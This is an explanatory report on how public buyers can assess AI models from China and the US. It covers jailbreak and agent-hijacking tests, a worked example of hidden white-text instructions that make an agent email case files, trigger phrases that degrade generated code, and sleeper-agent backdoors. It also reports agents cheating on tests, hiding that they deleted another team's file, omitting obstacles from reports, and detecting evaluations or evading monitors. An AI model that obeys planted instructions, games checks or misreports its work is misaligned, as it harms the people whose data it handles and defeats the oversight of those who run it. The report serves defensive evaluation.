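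R1-0528 was also much more vulnerable to jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, CAISI got it to respond to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These gaps should matter more to most buyers than party narratives, but nationality may not explain them. The models were similar in age, since R1-0528 and Opus 4 came out within a week of each other in May 2025, and GPT-5, gpt-oss and DeepSeek's V3.1 followed in August. But they differed in capability. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, or standard test, and solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. A weaker model might be easier to fool wherever it came from.

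The models also differed in openness. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but three of the four American models are closed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) notes that China has embraced open-weight models, so buyers comparing Chinese and American models are often comparing open models with closed ones. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that open-weight models did worst when the American security company Gray Swan began publishing safety scores for models in December 2026.

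The fairest comparison in CAISI's set would be between R1-0528 and gpt-oss, since both are open-weight models of roughly the same ability. On a widely used software repair test, R1-0528 solved 45 percent of tasks and gpt-oss 43 percent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 solved 63 and 67 percent. But NIST's announcement gives hijacking and jailbreaking figures only for the American models as a group. If gpt-oss resisted attacks about as well as GPT-5 did, that would be good evidence that the weakness is specific to DeepSeek. If it did much worse, open weights or lower ability would explain part of the gap.

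The White House directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the US commerce secretary introduced the evaluation by saying "American AI dominates." In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called it a political hit piece and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. He is right to separate those accusations from what CAISI measured. But the hijacking result doesn't depend on a backdoor, because a model that follows hidden instructions from a stranger is dangerous to its user even if its maker meant no harm.

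CAISI's later evaluations don't show whether the gap has closed. In the spring of 2026 it tested only the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the best American ones. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less, but V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

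In July 2026, CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The evaluation doesn't show whether Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, because the testers had switched off the safeguards around the closed American models to measure their full ability.

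The "12 times" figure therefore describes models from mid-2025 and covers only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. It is a good reason to test any DeepSeek model for hijacking before giving it access to email or files, but it is a weak estimate for Chinese models in general in late 2026.

### Security of the code that models write

A city may never use a model to write software, but its vendors probably do, and a flaw in a payment system can expose the same residents that a leaked case file would. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both tested whether Chinese models write worse code for some customers than for others.

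CrowdStrike looked for triggers, meaning details in the input that are irrelevant to the task but change a model's behavior. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 settings, most of which added a phrase about whom the code was for, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet." It sent each combination to each model five times, or 30,250 requests per model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time with no phrase added and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

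CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, a relative figure that an executive reading a headline may take to mean that half the code was unsafe. In absolute terms, the Tibet phrase added about eight vulnerable answers per hundred. Without any trigger, R1's rate of vulnerable answers was close to that of its Western rivals. Uren put the rate for one Western open-weight model at 16 percent.

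Uren also suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its worst results, since it gave the full rate for only this one very specific setting. The suspicion is reasonable, because each setting produced 250 answers and the rise amounts to about 20 more vulnerable ones. By a rough calculation, a rise that large would occur by chance in one or two of the 120 settings that added a phrase. But CrowdStrike reported statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and such effects would be unlikely to fall by chance on subjects that Chinese censors care about. R1 probably did write worse code for these customers, though the average difference may have been smaller than in the published example.

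The scoring adds some uncertainty. An AI judge rated all the answers, and when a CrowdStrike analyst checked it by rating 85 of them by hand, it was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random mistakes would tend to shrink a measured difference between settings rather than create one. A bias against code that mentions Tibet would be more serious, and a check of 85 answers drawn from 121 settings is too small to rule that out.

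CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a complete web application, using a prompt that combined several triggers, including a reference to Uyghurs. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time. When it asked for a football fan club's site instead, the flaws were much milder.

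CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggested "emergent misalignment," in which training a model on one narrow matter makes it behave badly in others. A model that learns to treat Falun Gong as bad may carry that association into programming tasks and write worse code. If that is what happened, censorship and insecure code have a common cause, and a model's origin would predict insecure code because it predicts censorship.

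Booz Allen tested the idea on newer models by comparing the code each model wrote for an unspecified user with the code it wrote for a US government agency. The company made 3,389 test runs and scored 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities.

| Model | Maker's country | Change in vulnerability score with a US agency as user | Refusals of China-related tasks for US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | China | +130% | 54% |
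| MiniMax M2.5 | China | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | −18% | 2% |

The two models that refused most also had the largest increases in flaws, which fits CrowdStrike's explanation. But Kimi refused about a third of the political tasks and its code did not get worse. The 130 percent figure is for Qwen3-Coder only. It does not represent the risk of "Chinese AI" in general, because the scores for Kimi and DeepSeek barely changed.

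The percentages also measure change, so they don't show which model writes the safest code. Help Net Security reported that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models in Booz Allen's tests, below Claude's. A buyer who chose the American model for secure code would have turned down the one that scored best.

The study can't show much about American models, because it included only one. Even if nationality made no difference, that model would have had a one-in-five chance of getting the best change score. To find out whether Claude's result comes from being American or from something Anthropic in particular does, Booz Allen would have had to test OpenAI's and Google's models too.

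Booz Allen's descriptions of the users are also a problem. In some experiments it gave each model a longer backstory, or persona. The American persona works for a defense contractor, must meet named security standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code," while the neutral persona has no security instructions. A model that writes safer code for the American persona may simply be following instructions. Booz Allen evidently saw this problem, since it also wrote a Chinese persona with equivalent standards and a short prompt that mentions only a US federal agency. The example printed with the chart resembles the short prompt, but the chart's title refers to a "persona," so it isn't certain which one produced the numbers. If it was the American persona, Claude's 18 percent improvement proves little, and Qwen's result looks even worse, because Qwen would have written less secure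 code after being told that security mattered.

Booz Allen attributed the 2,373 runs it left unscored, 70 percent of the total, to refusals. But the average refusal rate across the five models was only about 35 percent even on the China-related tasks, where refusals should be most common. Many runs must have gone unscored for another reason, perhaps because the tasks produced no new code to score. Without knowing that reason, a buyer can't tell whether the 1,016 scored runs are typical of the rest.

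Some of the refusals may have come from cloud providers' filters rather than the models, since Booz Allen ran some of its trials through cloud services and others on local copies. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, found that some of its own refusal figures for Kimi K3 reflected the provider's filters as well as the model. It also found that some measures of bad behavior changed several-fold with the configuration, and it warned against using any single score for policy.

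In Hirundo's tests, Mills reported, a version of Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to write vulnerable code for a "US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. Booz Allen found a far larger effect in the same direction, though the two comparisons aren't quite the same. Two companies have now found a problem with Qwen3-Coder, and a vendor that uses it for government software should take that seriously. These results don't show how the next Chinese model will behave, and Kimi's score is a reason not to assume the worst.

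### Faults in American models

A city that rejects every Chinese bid still has to choose among American models, which differ from one another at least as much as the Chinese models in Booz Allen's tests did. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to write persuasive material on harmful subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without a jailbreak. A buyer who knew only that these models were American could not have predicted this difference.

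Gray Swan found a similar spread when it tested for reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies whoever scores its work but doesn't properly do the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so results from a second tester would be useful, though a link to OpenAI wouldn't explain why Anthropic's models also did well.

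GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored best on that test, has a different fault, unrelated to politics or any government. When OpenAI introduced the model in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the model failed more often than its predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduced the omissions. In the social services department, the model could write a fluent summary of a case file without mentioning that the medical report failed to open, and a caseworker would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

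American models have done more alarming things than leave out a missing file. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (August 2026) describes an AI model that created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

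An American origin doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Brinsa (2026) reported in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that all four refused at first but later gave the testers information that the office judged usable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to measure how often this happens, so they don't contradict CAISI's finding that DeepSeek complied far more often.

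Nobody has run most of these tests on a broad set of models from both countries, so the results don't show that American models behave worse than Chinese ones, or equally badly. They do show that knowing the supplier's country is no substitute for examining the model. They also suggest different checks, since a buyer who thinks only about China will ask about Taiwan and Tibet but may never check whether the system reports that it couldn't open a file.

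### What further training changes

Cognition is the most detailed public case of a company training a Chinese model further. It is based in San Francisco and sells an AI programming agent, Devin, to large financial institutions and government agencies. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) explained in *SWE-1.7*, the company's July launch page, that they had trained the new model of the same name from a Kimi K2.7 base and were offering it in Devin.

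The next day, Cognition (2026) wrote that concerns about Chinese base models "are real." In its tests, Kimi K2.7 completed 87 percent of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. Cognition said it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically for trustworthiness and that the model matched American ones on the same evaluations. It also described a surveillance task that K2.7 carried out in all eight attempts, while SWE-1.7 refused each time and pointed out the civil rights and privacy problems.

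The 87 percent figure may partly reflect how Cognition chose the tasks. If it chose them because other models refuse them, any model trained to refuse different things would look bad by comparison. The figure also measures excessive compliance, which is the opposite of censorship. Booz Allen found that an earlier Kimi model didn't help US agencies readily enough with work on China, while Cognition found that K2.7 helped too readily with surveillance. The first fault follows fairly naturally from Chinese rules. The second may only mean that Moonshot put less effort into teaching its model to refuse, and Gemini 3 Pro's results show that an American developer can leave a similar gap.

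Cognition also tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. Thorbecke wrote in the Taipei Times that trigger words made no statistically meaningful difference on newer models or on Cognition's own. This is the best evidence so far that the behavior CrowdStrike found in R1 was particular to that model or its generation. But a test with too few runs can miss a small effect, and R1's effect was only about eight percentage points in the one setting with a published rate. Cognition's result is also hard to reconcile with the findings on Qwen3-Coder, unless that model is an exception.

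Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells banks and agencies a product built on a Chinese model, and would lose business if they refused to buy such products. Even K2.7's bad score helps Cognition, by making its own training look more valuable. When it joined an alliance with Nvidia to support open models, Cognition argued that its results showed the risks "aren't inherent to open models" and that careful further training could substantially reduce them. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from a seller that wrote the test, trained the model to do well on trustworthiness and reported the score.

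Others have had less success, including the developers whose models Colville and colleagues tested for information guidance. Hirundo found that "uncensored" versions of Qwen, altered to stop refusing requests, kept their political bias. Mills reported that removing the safeguards exposed the existing bias instead of producing a neutral model.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Removing a model's refusals leaves its learned answers about Taiwan in place and may simply produce more of them. Cognition trained its model toward particular behavior and measured that behavior in programming tasks, where refusals are easy to count. Colville and colleagues looked for any trace of slant in written answers, which is a much stricter standard. A bank that buys Devin to write software can reasonably give more weight to Cognition's kind of test, but a ministry that wants a derived model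 to draft briefings on East Asia should care more about what Colville and colleagues found. Neither buyer learns much from knowing that the vendor is American, or that the base model is Chinese, without knowing what the vendor trained the model to do.

Such results also go out of date quickly. By late November 2026, Cognition had released two successors to SWE-1.7. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), the latest is built on a different base model, Kimi K3, and is much better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting security flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. A bank that approved Devin in July because SWE-1.7 refused the surveillance task would have to ask Cognition to run that task again.

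## The case for controlling the hosting and testing the model

A bank that asks Cognition to rerun a test after each update accepts a Chinese base model and checks the product instead of screening by origin. People who favor this approach would let the city's social services department use a model from any country, as long as the department or a host it trusts runs the weights, limits what the system can do and tests how it behaves.

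Each of these conditions deals with a different risk. Local hosting keeps the case files away from the maker. If the locally hosted system can open only the file a caseworker is working on, and can't reach the internet or send anything, a bad answer results only in a bad draft. The model's own tendencies remain a risk, which the department can measure by having the model summarize a few hundred files and checking the results.

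Controlling the hosting and testing the model also make up for each other's weaknesses. Cohere saw Qwen attempt the upload in fewer than one call in 100,000, so a buyer would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Blocking the model's network access is far quicker and prevents the upload however rarely the model attempts it. Permission settings can't stop a model from leaving a diagnosis out of a summary, but a test can show roughly how often that happens.

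This approach also protects the buyer from American suppliers. When Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026, its customers immediately lost access to them. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy of the weights on a city's server. Thorbecke argued in the Taipei Times that a company buying a closed American model has to trust the supplier with its data, while a company that downloads a Chinese model can inspect it and run it in a closed environment.

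The Swedish government already judges American and Chinese online services by how they handle data. Its Government Offices blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude after a review of AI tools at a transport authority found "problematic" uses, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Euronews. Both joined DeepSeek on a list of tools the government had not approved because of risks to data.

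### What the Swedish Defence Research Agency concluded

The clearest official support for this view comes from the Swedish Defence Research Agency's 2026 study of DeepSeek. The agency found no technical backdoors (hidden functions that would let an outsider misuse the system). According to Thorbecke, it concluded that government bodies could use DeepSeek's models if they first carried out a local security analysis and modified the models for the intended work. It did not recommend DeepSeek's public web service or mobile app for government work.

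The agency gave different answers for DeepSeek's products depending on who runs them. Only the web service and the app send users' files to DeepSeek. The agency's conclusion is more persuasive on this point than Cognition's because a defense agency has good reason to be suspicious of Chinese technology and has no AI product to sell.

But the agency's approval depends on its two conditions, and a small city may not be able to meet either. Juhlin, a project leader at RISE, similarly thinks that running a model locally gives an organization better opportunities to test it and restrict its use, but requires technical and organizational maturity.

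An analyst can look for a backdoor in ordinary software by reading the code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, so an analyst mostly has to try inputs and watch what happens. The agency found no backdoors, but how reassuring that is depends on how many inputs it tried and how it chose them, and Thorbecke's column includes neither detail.

### How a locally run agent can still leak files

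Agent hijacking, in which a stranger's hidden instructions divert an agent, works just as well when the agent runs entirely on the city's own servers. Suppose the department's agent can read letters, open case files and send email. A letter arrives containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the five largest case files to a certain address. A caseworker wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent would read it with the rest of the letter.

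CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents generally combine their developer's instructions and the material they are working on into one input. The model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's text from a stranger's. If it follows the white text, it opens the files with its own permissions and sends them through the city's mail server. The model's maker plays no part in this, and where the model is hosted makes no difference.

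CAISI measured how often such attacks work in simulated offices, where an agent came across planted instructions while doing an ordinary task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best previously known attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks aimed at this model, and the best succeeded 81 percent of the time. The rates are out of date, but the gap between them still matters for testing, because a department that had tested only the known attacks would have thought its agent fairly safe.

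The second lesson is that attackers can try again. CAISI planted instructions for an agent to carry out five tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent with a single attempt to 80 percent with 25 attempts. Some tasks must have been much harder to bring about than others, because 25 independent attempts with a 57 percent chance each would almost always include at least one success. The average also combined sending a harmless email with stealing a user's files. CAISI noted that the data theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage, so a buyer should ask for its success rate separately.

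Newer models still have the problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. The choice of model still matters, because the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, but the more capable models weren't always more resistant.

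In the contest, attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way around. Someone testing a cheap open-weight model could therefore start with attacks that have worked on the most resistant models.

The right permissions are the better defense. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that this kind of theft needs an agent that can see private data, read text from strangers and send something out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft. The department could let one system read letters and draft replies but allow only a caseworker to send them. But an agent that can't send anything saves less work, which weakens the reason for buying one.

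A department that wants to keep all three has to restrict what each one allows. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), a study of hijacking attacks on an agent setup for DeepSeek, warns that a setup with a capable sandbox (a sealed-off environment) or an approval step can still be exposed if it passes a stranger's text to the model without labeling its source or limiting what the model does next. The study recommends labeling each piece of text by source and trust level, making hidden characters visible, and checking the details of each action. The department could, for example, let the agent send email only to addresses already on file for the case. A thief's address would then fail the check even if the model had followed the thief's instructions.

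### How many runs a claim needs

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one good answer proves very little. Suppose it fails at a task with a fixed probability p, and each run is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually take the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures to be the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, that is close to 3/n.

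| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row fits one of Cognition's results. Its SWE-1.7 model refused a surveillance task in all eight attempts, but a model that complies almost a third of the time could still produce that result. The comparison with the base model, which carried out the task all eight times, is much stronger evidence. If the two models behaved alike, a split this complete would occur by chance less than once in 6,000 such tests. Eight runs can be enough to show a very large difference between two models, but not to show that the better one is safe.

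Even a 1 percent failure rate may be too high. If the department summarizes 20,000 files a year, it would get about 200 bad summaries. The same rate is worse when the failure is a successful hijacking, because an attacker can choose how often to try. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

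Comparing two failure rates takes more work than bounding one. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time normally and 27.2 percent of the time when the customer was in Tibet. A buyer who wants to know whether a new model has the same fault would normally set two standards. If there is no real difference, the test should wrongly report one only 5 percent of the time (the significance level). If there is a real difference of this size, the test should detect it 80 percent of the time (the power). The number of runs needed for each condition is then approximately:

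(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) ÷ (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

The first bracket comes from the two standards, the second reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the size of the difference. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many runs. CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each setting, and a test of that size would detect a real difference this large only about 60% of the time.

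The buyer needs 820 runs to check one trigger this way. If it checks ten triggers, it also has to set a stricter standard for each one, because running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. With the usual correction for multiple tests, each condition needs about 700 runs, so the ten triggers and the condition with no trigger need about 7,700 in total.

The computing may be cheap, but someone has to judge the answers. If a caseworker takes five minutes to check a summary against its file, 820 summaries take 68 hours. A program can score the answers faster, but the scoring method affects the result. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* counted 13.6 percent of a certain type of disguised attack as fully successful under one scoring method and about 9 percent under another. Signs such as a call to the targeted tool didn't always mean that the agent had done what the attacker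 wanted.

Booz Allen wrote in its technical appendix that most companies' acceptance tests run each variant of a prompt only once, which gives them one sample of the model's behavior instead of a measurement. That is right for any particular prompt, because a single clean run rules out almost nothing, as the first row of the table shows. Booz Allen repeated its own key tests up to 15 times, which is better but still leaves a wide margin of error for any single prompt.

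But running each prompt once isn't always a mistake. If the department has the model summarize each of 300 typical case files once, it learns about as much about the average failure rate as the table suggests. That is a better test than summarizing one file 300 times, which would show only how the model handles that file. Single runs are inadequate when the buyer wants to know whether a particular detail, such as a mention of Tibet, changes the answers. They are also inadequate when there are only eight, which is probably the more common problem.

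### Triggers that nobody thinks to test

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen could write lists of subjects to test, including Tibet and Falun Gong, because the subjects of Chinese censorship are well known. But a deliberately planted trigger could be any phrase, date or name. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion possible three-word phrases, too many for any buyer to try.

Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that standard safety training can fail to remove such a trigger. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Further training on prompts designed to provoke the flawed behavior could teach the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the triggers themselves, so the experiment did not show that any commercial model has one, but it did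 show why a long series of clean tests can't rule one out.

Researchers have since made some progress in finding hidden behavior without guessing what triggers it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read the answers, failed.

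*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner for triggers planted in a model. Models tend to memorize the examples used to plant a trigger, so the scanner can extract fragments of those examples and check which ones change the model's internal activity in a characteristic way. The person running it needs the weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. A trigger that produces subtly insecure code is harder to detect because the code varies from one answer to the next.

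This research supports the hosting view in one respect, because both methods require access that a buyer of a closed service doesn't have. But DeepSeek and Qwen publish their weights without their full training data, so an outside team would have less to work with than the three successful teams did. A scan that finds nothing also doesn't rule out a problem.

The department therefore has to plan for a trigger it hasn't found. An attacker who knows the phrase still has to get it into the system, perhaps in a letter, and the triggered model can use only the tools the department has given it. If the model can only draft text, the damage is limited to a bad draft. A vendor that uses the model to write payment software has a harder problem, because any flawed code it writes leaves the restricted system and goes into a product. That vendor needs to test the code for security, whether a person or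 the model wrote it.

### Models that recognize a test

The arithmetic above assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That assumption is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

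If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more runs don't help. Three hundred clean runs would give a good estimate of its behavior during tests, but that estimate might be a poor guide to its behavior in everyday use in a social services department. The problem doesn't depend on the model's origin, since this example comes from an American developer that looked for it and published the result.

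Hosting the model offers a partial remedy. A department that runs the model itself can test it on closed cases from its own archive, using the same software and instructions as its caseworkers, without sending those files to anyone. Such a test is more representative than made-up puzzles and harder for the model to distinguish from real work. Once the system is in use, the department can keep checking a random sample of real summaries. These checks come too late to prevent the first failures, but they use real work, so there is no separate test for the model to detect.

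Reading the model's reasoning can help too. Booz Allen describes a case in which MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning, wrote the requested code anyway, and produced worse code than usual. Someone who saw only the code would have had no sign that the rule was involved. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it did something, so a tester can treat a suspicious passage as a warning, but the lack of one doesn't rule out a problem.

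### When the results expire

A test result applies to one set of weights in one setup. The department has to test again whenever it installs a new version of the model, changes the instructions or adds a tool. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* recommends repeating the full set of attacks after any change to the deployment. A department with its own copy can at least decide when the model changes and finish the new tests before it switches. A customer of an online service may learn of a change only after it happens.

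Some test results can still become outdated if the department keeps the old version. A measured rate of missing diagnoses should hold as long as the model, the setup and the kind of files stay the same. But resistance to hijacking can get worse even if the department changes nothing, because attackers invent new methods. In CAISI's tests, the attack success rate rose from 11 to 81 percent entirely because of better attacks on the same model.

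### Who could test for a small buyer

A department with two technicians won't run 7,700 trials or search a model's weights for triggers. But it can share testing with others, because a test of how a model answers can be useful to every buyer that uses the same weights with similar instructions. Sweden has 290 municipalities, and many of them need summaries of similar files. One well-run test could serve them all better than 290 tests of eight runs each.

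Sweden is planning an organization that could do this. A text published by Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, describes a shared "AI workshop" that would give public bodies secure infrastructure and expert support and let them share AI solutions. The government has also strengthened a program in which the data protection authority advises agencies while they try out new ideas, before putting them into use. That could help a department that wants to test a model on old case files but isn't sure whether the law allows it. The Swedish Tax Agency (Skatteverket) studied the conditions for such a workshop at the government's request. Its response, *Svar på regeringsuppdraget att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad*, covers what public administration needs to use AI, including the challenges state agencies face. A workshop that hosts a model for many municipalities could also test it, which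 would meet much of the Defence Research Agency's first condition.

Other testers may not share the department's interests or purposes. A cloud host knows the setup but wants to make the sale. Public institutes such as CAISI publish comparisons, mostly of dangerous abilities and resistance to attack. Developers also commission outside tests. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did so for V4 Pro, but that test concerned dangerous capabilities and did not cover summaries of case files.

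The department has to do some of the testing itself in any case. Nobody outside it knows which folders its agent can open or where it can send email, so a shared test can't show that a hijacked agent would be unable to leak a file. A technician can test this without statistics by listing everything the agent can do, trying to make it send a dummy file to an outside address, and checking whether the system blocks the message.

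For the rest, the department needs a summary that a manager without training can act on. With invented figures, it might read: "We gave this version of the model 300 closed case files, using your instructions. It didn't leave out a diagnosis in any of them. It could still do so in as many as 1 in 100 files, or 200 of your 20,000 files a year. We did not test letters in other languages. The test needs repeating if the model or the instructions change." The manager can then decide whether up to 200 missing diagnoses a year is acceptable if a caseworker reads every summary, and whether it would still be acceptable if no caseworker did. A score of 94 out of 100 wouldn't help with that decision, because the manager couldn't tell what went wrong in the other six.

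## The case for labels, and whether nonexperts read them correctly

A manager can act on a good test summary from one vendor, but can't compare it with five other bids unless all the vendors report the same things in the same way. People who favor labels would require a short standard format, like the nutrition panel on cereal. Each AI product would carry one line on where the buyer's data goes, one on what the system can do and one on how the model tends to behave.

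Buyers would then need to infer less from a brand. A local vendor that sends case files to a server in Beijing would have to disclose this on the label's data line. The "uses Chinese AI" notice that US officials considered would have only one line, which doesn't say where the data goes.

Labels might also change what vendors sell. *Security Update Labels* (Morgner, Mai and colleagues, 2019) starts from the standard economic argument that buyers won't pay extra for a quality they can't observe, so sellers have little reason to provide it.

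All this assumes that buyers understand each line and apply it to the right risk. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on labels for phone apps and connected devices, such as smart speakers. These labels cover data handling (what the company does with people's data) and sometimes device security (whether a stranger could break in). Data handling corresponds closely to data-flow risk in AI, and device security corresponds loosely to deployment risk. A connected light bulb has nothing like trained-in behavioral risk. The closest available clue to whether buyers could tell the AI risks apart is therefore whether people reading these labels can tell data handling from device security.

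### A two-layer label for connected devices

The most detailed design comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 22 privacy and security specialists for *Ask the Experts*, then surveyed them twice so that the specialists could weigh one another's arguments without meeting. The interviews produced 47 candidate facts for the label, and 30 of them had majority support in the last round. Only about seven people judged each fact, so a majority could be as small as four.

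Thirty facts are too many to read in a shop, so the label has two layers. The short layer goes on the box and covers things such as security updates, who can get into the device, what data the company stores and whether it shares or sells that data. A code on the box leads to a longer layer online, which is partly for experts who want to hold companies to account. One specialist argued that a company forced to list its device's open ports (channels through which other computers can connect) would have a reason to limit them, even if customers didn't understand the list.

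Ten of the specialists wanted separate sections for privacy and security, mostly because the label would be easier to read. One of the ten added that some buyers care more about one subject than the other. Eleven wanted the subjects combined, and most of them thought the two were too closely related to divide. One of the eleven feared that people would read the security section and skip the rest.

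The researchers then showed a label with separate sections to 15 people who had bought connected devices. All 15 understood the short layer and preferred the separate sections. One immediately understood what an end date for security updates meant and called it "planned obsolescence." But preferring separate sections doesn't prove that people judge the two risks separately, and 15 interviews can't show how common mistakes would be.

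### Which lines changed people's minds

In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception* (2021), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tested single lines of the label on 1,371 American crowdworkers. Each person imagined buying a smart speaker or smart light bulb with a suitable price and features. They read one line with a plain explanation, then rated how it changed their a sense of the device's risk and their willingness to buy it. Each person did this three times, with different lines.

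The researchers compared each line with a fairly neutral one about collecting data to run and improve the device. They reported the differences as odds ratios, which can make differences seem larger than they are. About 41 percent of people saw extra risk in the neutral line, or odds of roughly 0.7 to 1. For the line about selling data to third parties, the odds were 26.6 times as high, which works out to about 95 percent of people.

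| Line on the label | Subject | Odds of seeing more risk | Odds of being more willing to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sells data to third parties | Data handling | × 26.6 | ÷ 24.1 |
| No control over who can get into the device | Device security | × 19.1 | ÷ 16.3 |
| No security updates | Device security | × 9.6 | ÷ 8.4 |
| Company patches flaws within a month on average | Device security | × 3.1 | ÷ 3.0 |
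| Internal and outside security audits | Device security | ÷ 2.7 | × 1.6 |
| Automatic security updates | Device security | ÷ 9.9 | × 4.3 |
| Login needs a second proof of identity | Device security | ÷ 45.6 | × 8.3 |
| Company keeps nothing in the cloud | Data handling | ÷ 50.9 | × 13.7 |
| Company shares data with nobody | Data handling | ÷ 50.9 | × 18.5 |

Label lines on both subjects evidently affected people, but nearly all of them changed how risky people thought the device was more than how willing they were to buy it. For example, 89 percent of people thought a second proof of identity made the device safer, but many of them were no more willing to buy it, mainly because extra logins are a nuisance. The effects would probably all be smaller in a real shop, where each line would compete with the rest of the label, the price and the brand.

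Industry guidelines advise companies to patch the most severe flaws within a month, yet 78 percent of people thought that an average patching time of one month made the device riskier. Of the 122 people who saw that figure, 68 didn't know whether a month was long or short. Far fewer took patching itself as a sign of insecurity. Only 8 of the 253 people who saw a line about patching times gave that reason. Another 5 of 125 took "no security updates" to mean that the device was too secure to need any.

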